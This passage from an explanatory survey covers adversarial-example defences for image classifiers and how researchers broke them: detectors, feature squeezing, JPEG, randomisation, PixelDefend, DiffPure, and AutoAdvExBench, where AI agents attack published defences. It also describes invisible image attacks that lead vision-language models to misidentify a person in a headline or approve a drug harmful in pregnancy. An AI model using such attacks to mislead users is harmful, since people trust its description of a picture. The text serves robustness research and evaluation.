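Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the dataset. The lowest-ranked patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, which is almost always black. Ordinary attacks change the border, but an attack doesn't have to. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, so the detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST.

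The strongest of the ten detectors ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on it failed, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector worked. They succeeded only after changing the attack's loss. The new attack needed almost visible changes to the digits, but its changes to photographs remained invisible. They considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

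A defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) called this an open question and tested nine defences against black-box attackers who adapt to the defence. Carlini and Wagner's results are discouraging, because when the attacker trained a copy of a detector on different images, adversarial examples made for the copy usually evaded the original too.

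### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses simple image processing to detect adversarial images. The system classifies the original image and copies that have been smoothed or given fewer colour levels. A small adversarial change may not survive this processing, so the system rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Xu and colleagues reported detecting about 98% of adversarial digits and 85% of adversarial photographs, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of clean images.

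He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks for each kind of squeezing and for the combined detector, and all of them succeeded with small changes. They also tested a group of other detectors working together, which was not much harder to evade than its individual members. An attacker can look for one change that evades every detector in the group, and changes that evaded one detector often evaded others too.

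### Encoding, compression and random resizing

The next table gives the results for the nine defences from ICLR 2018. The claimed figures come from the designers' own tests, and a dash means Athalye and colleagues give no comparable figure. The budget is 8/255 unless the table lists a different one.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
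| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, including JPEG | ImageNet, $L_2$ | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $L_2$ | – | 55% |
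| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, about 4/255 | 16% | 15% |

The defences in the last two rows both held up, but PGD adversarial training is more useful. Cascade adversarial training, which uses stored examples from an earlier network alongside new one-step examples, kept its score because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed little robustness. PGD adversarial training is more than 70% accurate at the same small perturbation budget.

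The thermometer encoding defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Without adversarial training, the encoded network was no more robust than an ordinary one, and its accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual perturbation budget. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the network against an attack that handled the encoding badly, so it never learned to resist a better one.

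JPEG compression discards fine detail, and with it some of an attacker's changes. Guo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet along with cropping, reducing the number of colours, and two more elaborate methods. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Their best accuracies exceeded 60%, and they thought it crucial that an attacker could not know the random choices in advance. Athalye and colleagues defeated each method separately. They reduced the strongest method's accuracy to 0% with changes no larger than the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered.

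Compression can make an attack easier. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compared changes made to an image before compression with changes made after it. Compressing an altered image can remove part of the alteration. But compression also brings a clean image closer to the boundary between two labels, so an attacker who alters the compressed version can change its label with a smaller alteration. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, FGSM left a network 23.4% accurate on uncompressed images and 8.5% on compressed ones.

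This comparison probably overstates the effect. Evans and colleagues did not retrain their networks on compressed images, so some of the errors may come from the compression alone. PGD reduced one of their CIFAR-10 networks to 0% accuracy with or without compression, which suggests that the order matters mainly for weak attacks. Still, a service that receives already compressed images shouldn't count the compression as protection.

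Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that enlarges each image by a random amount and surrounds it with a border of random width. They considered an attack that would work across many of these random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out this attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

### Cleaning the image with a generative model

A more ambitious kind of preprocessing uses a generative model, trained on ordinary images, to replace a suspicious image with a more typical one. PixelDefend searches near the received image for a version to which its model assigns a higher probability. Its designers thought attacking the whole system would be impractical, because the cleaning takes so many steps that gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing those gradients and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. PixelDefend did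 not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

Defense-GAN replaces an image of a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which even a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and often moves the image away from the adversarial example. A second attack that accounted for this succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from errors in its search, which is a poor reason to trust it.

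Diffusion models produce much better images than these early generators. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one in DiffPure, which adds noise to the input image to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step. They reported about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, similar to the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Their attack had to estimate gradients through a long, random computation, and small errors in those estimates can make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2023, Lee and Kim tested DiffPure with more accurate gradients averaged over repeated runs and measured less than 50% accuracy.

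DiffPure lost a large part of its claimed robustness but, unlike most of the 2018 defences, kept some. Later attacks may reduce it further. Claims of robustness are better supported when a diffusion model is used within randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof.

### One defence from claim to attack

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. It gives the network several versions of an image at once, at different resolutions and with random noise and shifts. It takes predictions from the network's inner layers as well as its last one, and combines them to limit the influence of any single confident prediction. An attacker would have to fool many layers at many resolutions with the same change to the image.

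They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the record. They also found that when they changed an image to raise the network's score for a class, the changes began to look like that class to a person, whereas changes made for an ordinary network look like noise. This suggested that the network relied on the same features as people do.

In November 2024, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr published an attack on the defence. They found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions both masked the gradients. When they adapted standard attacks to these two features, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the version they tested fell from about 60% to below 15%. The defence had seemed robust mostly because AutoAttack, which nobody had adapted to its design, failed against it.

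The recognisable shapes were real, but they were weak evidence of robustness. They showed what the network responds to when an attacker follows its averaged gradients, but other damaging changes can exist in directions those gradients do not reveal. Such pictures deserve much less weight in judging a new defence than an adaptive attack by someone outside the design team.

### Why weak tests persist

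An attacker needs only one method that works, while a designer has to show that none does. At some point the designer has to stop trying new attacks. Designers usually test their own defences and hope the attacks fail, so even a designer who has tried an adaptive attack in good faith may see little reason to suspect that a failed attack was flawed.

Published attacks are also hard to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues observe that most earlier papers show only the final, successful attack and leave out the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it. They suspect this is partly why designers reuse old attacks unchanged, so they described their work on all thirteen defences, starting with their first reading of each paper.

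Independent testing takes time and brings little credit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Papers on attacks therefore tend to cover eight or more defences, and outside researchers may never test a defence left out of these papers.

The code for published defences is often unusable. The AutoAdvExBench team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences against adversarial examples and selected a varied set of 211 with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers. They blame outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They don't suggest that the other papers are wrong, but outsiders can't check a defence's accuracy without running it.

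### Whether AI agents can do the testing

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break published defences unaided. Its main part contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers. The other part contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published ideas in short, clear code for students to attack.

The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the usual $L_\infty$ budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy under attack is less than half of clean accuracy. Ready-made coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that works through the task in stages, from running the classifier to a full iterative attack.

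The first two rows below come from the original version of March 2025. The version published that July added the other two.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents together | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving both six and nine successes out of 51.)

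Most failures to break a defence had little to do with its robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and successfully attacked 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

The highest possible score is also below 100%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because 44.04% is more than half of its clean accuracy (43.57%), the network would count as unbroken by AutoAttack on this benchmark. The team included only a few defences based on adversarial training, but any truly robust one lowers the highest possible score.

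A successful attack does not always prove that a defence is broken, since the team sometimes used simplified versions or settings that did not suit the defence. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training. This probably made little difference, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

The best single agent broke 21% of research defences in the first version and 30% in the second, four months later. These are the latest published scores, and newer models would probably do better. In the original tests, each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, a designer has little excuse not to run an agent before publishing, though an expert should still attack the defence afterwards.

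### Whether small changes matter in practice

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter outside the laboratory. As the first section described, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who needed to change an image invisibly and found no convincing case. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues reported from experience in industry that people who attack real machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics and do not compute gradients, and that security teams therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

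Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on commercial vision-language models appeared earlier, accept that simpler methods have often been enough, such as putting a sticker on a sign to confuse a car. But they argue that people now ask AI systems whether a news photograph is genuine or which of several products to buy. In these cases the change must be invisible so that the user believes the system is judging the picture on the screen. Training the system to be truthful or to refuse harmful requests does not help, because it accurately reports what it has wrongly recognised and breaks no rule that it could detect.

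One example is a picture that leads a model to approve a drug as safe during pregnancy when it can harm the fetus. The attacks have limits, since no picture will make a model with access to current news produce the false claim that a living celebrity died today. But if the attacker also writes the question, they can alter a photograph of a headline about an unnamed dead billionaire so that the model identifies the person as Elon Musk. A reader who sees the headline and the answer together may wrongly conclude that Musk has died.

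This is good evidence that such attacks are possible and easy to carry out, since they use a method from 2016 and need no access to the target's internals. It is weaker evidence that anyone is using them, because the researchers carried out the attacks themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues were describing what real attackers do, so the two findings are compatible. A company that filters uploaded images should probably deal first with cropping, re-filming and other crude tricks. A company whose users rely on a model's description of a picture has more reason to worry about changes those users can't see.

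A third group values the research mainly for what it reveals about how networks learn. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that an ordinary network gave them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The whole training set looked mislabelled to people, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice.

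On this view, an adversarial example is often a sign that the network has learned a pattern that does predict the label but is easily altered, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed data. That would help explain why so many attempts to filter out adversarial changes failed, since the network uses the same kind of pattern to label clean images. This view does not explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiment does not show how much of a network's accuracy depends on such patterns.

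The failure of thermometer encoding on its own is modest evidence against the theory that near-linear behaviour at the input is the whole cause of adversarial examples. If the theory were right, the encoding should have helped, but it brought no measurable gain without adversarial training. The evidence is only modest because the encoded network may still have been nearly linear on a coarser scale.
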